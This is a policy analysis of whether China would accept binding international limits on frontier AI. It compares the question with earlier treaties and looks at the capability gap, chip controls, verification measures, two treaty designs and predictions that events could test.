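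China's binding limits on AI are domestic. Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content, data and security, and many must first pass a security assessment. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, combines support for research with measures against AI's risks (Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025)). The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company or laboratory develops without offering them to the public. They also give other countries no rights, and China can change them at any time. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could produce an international limit, but the experts have until late 2028 to finish a text.

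## Which of the earlier conditions hold for AI rules

China joined most of the agreements that required little sacrifice from it. It accepted more demanding ones only when it received money for doing so or would otherwise have been almost the only country to refuse. An international limit on advanced AI would probably require a substantial sacrifice from China, so its decision would depend on the terms and on which other countries accepted them.

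### Cost: would a limit keep China behind?

The test ban hurt China because it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States. A halt to AI development could hurt China in a similar way if American models are well ahead, but estimates of the gap vary.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

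In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of web coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind, and no less than four. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing bodies found it "significantly below" the best recent models at hacking.

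In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But scores bunch together when a test is too easy for the best models, so a 3 percent gap can represent months of work. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. China is probably still several months behind.

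The disadvantages for China would depend on what the agreement limited. If all countries stopped training new models, China would stay behind. If they could still train models as strong as today's best, China could catch up within months. That would suit China better, but the United States would find it harder to accept because it would lose its lead.

A third option is a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Suppose the cap is 100 units, the largest American training run has used 300 and the largest Chinese one 60. The United States would have to cut its largest runs by two thirds, while China could still expand its own. But the United States would keep the models it had already trained, as it kept its nuclear test data in 1996. It could also use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of those models.

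Catching up would not necessarily make China more willing to accept a limit. It has also refused limits on missiles in which it leads.

### Payment: could chips replace the Multilateral Fund?

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to offer China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries buy them only if they follow agreed safety rules. The closest precedent is the missile bargains, in which the United States allowed satellite launches on Chinese rockets in return for pledges from China.

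The Multilateral Fund paid for new refrigerator production lines, which helped China do without CFCs. Giving China more chips in return for joining an AI agreement would help it train the stronger models that the agreement was meant to limit, unless inspectors could tell how China used the chips.

China may not want the chips enough either. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China is accepting worse chips for now to depend less on the United States, so an offer of chips that Washington could withdraw would not be very attractive.

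Access to American models would probably be worth even less. Moonshot and other Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

China's offers of AI training to developing countries make it harder for China to ask for aid as a poor country. Still, China pays for climate projects abroad while refusing the duties of a developed country. In AI talks, it is more likely to ask for an end to chip controls than for money.

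### Penalty: what could China still lose?

China had a reason to join the ozone treaty because membership would spare it from the treaty's trade bans. American chip controls, by contrast, already apply to China, and signing an AI agreement would not automatically end them. The United States tightened the controls again in November, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

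Belfield argues that his scheme would improve on this, because China would at least have a way to get the controls relaxed. The few companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are in the United States and allied countries, so a small group of countries could enforce the rule. But each Chinese advance in chipmaking would weaken the threat.

Governments could also refuse to buy AI services from countries outside an agreement, much as parties to the ozone treaty stopped buying refrigerators containing CFCs from non-members. But that treaty's members made up nearly the whole market. An AI agreement without most developing countries would leave China plenty of customers, and nobody can easily stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

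Some American strategists have a harsher penalty in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on a country's AI infrastructure would deter it from trying to dominate through superintelligence. This might discourage a race, but the penalty would be for seeking dominance, not for refusing to sign a treaty. No earlier agreement that China joined relied on such threats.

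### Standing: who would criticise China?

In 1996, China was left as the only major power still testing nuclear weapons. It is not isolated in the same way on AI, because no major power has stopped development and the United States opposes global rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when President Trump repeated that opposition in Shenzhen in November, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China could look more responsible than the United States without accepting any limit.

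On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of two other American companies, OpenAI and xAI, agreed. Two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The research firm Omdia thinks China sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian report.

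Guo was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could solve the problem. On 8 December a reporter asked his colleague Mao Ning whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. According to 张 (2026) in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*, she said China supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations and a framework with broad consensus, but she did not answer yes or no.

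The question to Mao was about Amodei's view that the industry should not pause without a global agreement that includes China. Each side can therefore cite the other as its reason for not moving first. China would face pressure like that of 1996 only if the United States and several other governments had already accepted a limit.

### Checking: what has China accepted before?

Several of the proposed checks resemble ones that China already allows.

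| Proposed check | Nearest earlier case | China's response then |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns advanced chips | Declarations of chemicals and nuclear exports | Accepted |
| Remote signals showing whether chips are in use | Test ban monitoring stations | Accepted, but data stopped in 2018–19 |
| Visits to declared data centres | Routine chemical inspections | Accepted hundreds |
| Visits to suspected secret data centres | Challenge inspections | Resisted, then accepted with limits |
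| Foreign testing of unreleased models | None close | No precedent |
| Chips that outsiders can locate or switch off | None | No precedent |

Belfield suggests that a chip register could start with reports from six companies, five American and one Taiwanese. These reports would cover most chips China imports but not those it makes. An auditor could check chips remotely by sending a mathematical problem to a random selection of them. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would not learn what it was calculating.

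Data-centre inspections could also be narrow. Belfield proposes letting inspectors check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. This resembles the "managed access" that helped protect secrets under the chemical weapons treaty. But one data centre can serve both a shopping website and an army, so China could declare its most important sites off limits on security grounds.

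China would probably object most to chips that foreigners could control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any.

The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory, suggests a partial solution. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the aircraft or provide its own, and that the members agreed on the sensors in advance. China might similarly accept monitoring equipment that it helped build. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, found that sharing nuclear safety technology required more trust as the technology grew more complex, because explaining it exposed more secrets. This is a reason to prefer simple checks, such as counting chips, over tests of the models themselves.

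### What researchers expect

Some researchers think equal treatment would be decisive. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

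China's record only partly supports this. The NPT openly treats countries unequally, but China joined because the treaty put it among the states allowed to have nuclear weapons. China may care less about equality among all countries than about equality with the United States. Boudreaux and colleagues are also not optimistic about an early deal, because they think the major powers would first have to agree on what makes AI competition stable.

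Belfield expected an international AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. He gave three reasons, all of which still apply: general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to chip controls, and American fears of Chinese spying.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes, but does not predict, that China signs a computing cap along with the NATO countries. In his scenario, countries keep the agreement mainly to protect their reputations, and they take the danger of AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. He bases the assumption about danger partly on a 2023 warning that leading AI figures in China and the United States signed.

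Concern for its reputation helped persuade China to sign the test ban treaty, but was not enough to make it ratify the treaty. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a limit on self-improving AI, but the Chinese scientists' signatures don't show what their government believes. The government has endorsed human control in general terms but has made no international commitment to that limit.

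Recent diplomacy gives more support to those who expect declarations without real limits. Bessent, the official who described the Shenzhen agreement on military AI, said it covered "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

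### Two treaty designs

Finke's joint cap and Belfield's chip agreement show how much design matters. Under Finke's plan, the NATO countries and China would limit the computing power used in any training run. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set conditions for raising the cap. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre.

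China would probably dispute the voting rules for an AI agreement, because NATO's 32 members could vote together. In the test ban talks, China wanted every inspection to require approval by a two-thirds majority.

Under Belfield's plan, the United States and its allies would write the safety rules and decide who could buy advanced chips. China could qualify later by following the rules and accepting checks. This would put it in the position it had with the missile club, which had its own rules and could turn China away. The theories already tested on China's record suggest different responses to the two designs:

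| Explanation | Joint cap | Allied chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most benefit for least obligation (Kim) | Joins if the cap is above its own plans or brings chips | Complies only if the chips are worth more than the secrets it exposes |
| Social influence (Johnston) | Joins if it would otherwise be alone | Stays out, since few governments would blame it |
| Socialisation (Kent) | More likely after smaller agreements have worked | Unlikely, as it has no part in the talks |
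| Bargaining power (Kastner and colleagues) | Holds out for concessions, then joins | Stays out while it can manage alone |
| Domestic politics (Weiss and Wallace) | Depends on whether ministries and companies disagree | Resists, as a foreign rule on a central issue unites them |
| American pressure (Medeiros) | Joins if the United States offers enough | Gives partial pledges and reads them narrowly |

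Most of these explanations suggest that the joint cap has the better chance. The most informative test would be an American offer to accept an equal cap without relaxing chip controls. If other governments also backed the cap, the social influence explanation predicts that China would eventually sign. The bargaining explanation predicts that China would keep demanding chips, because a joint cap could not work without China's participation.

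The allied agreement might change China's behaviour even if China doesn't join. China has complained about the Australia Group, but it has also written a chemical export list much like the group's. It could likewise copy some Western safety rules into its own law.

Enforcement would be a problem under either design. China struggled to supervise its small foam makers under the ozone treaty. Far fewer companies can train the most advanced models, which makes supervision easier, but local officials may want to protect a company that brings investment and prestige.

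### Predictions that events could disprove

These predictions follow from the comparison with earlier agreements. Some are conditional, because the most useful tests have not happened yet.

1. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Any joint text on AI will cover human control, communication or misuse, without limiting the models either country may train. A shared limit on training would disprove this.
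2. China will not accept a binding cap on training before the end of 2028 unless the United States accepts the same cap first or at the same time. If China signs alone, concern about falling behind mattered less than the test ban suggests.
3. If formal talks on a cap begin, China will ask for looser chip controls. If it signs without asking, the bargaining explanation is wrong in this case.
4. If the United States and its allies create a chip agreement without China, China will not apply to join within two years, even if members can buy better chips. An application would show that it values the chips more than its recent orders suggest.
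5. China will accept visits to declared civilian data centres before it lets foreigners switch off chips or inspect military models. If it accepts either of those first, the chemical weapons precedent is a poor guide.
6. If the United States, Britain and the European Union all adopt a binding limit and most developing countries support it, China will announce at least a matching voluntary limit within two years. If it holds out despite that isolation, the pressure that worked in 1996 no longer works on AI.
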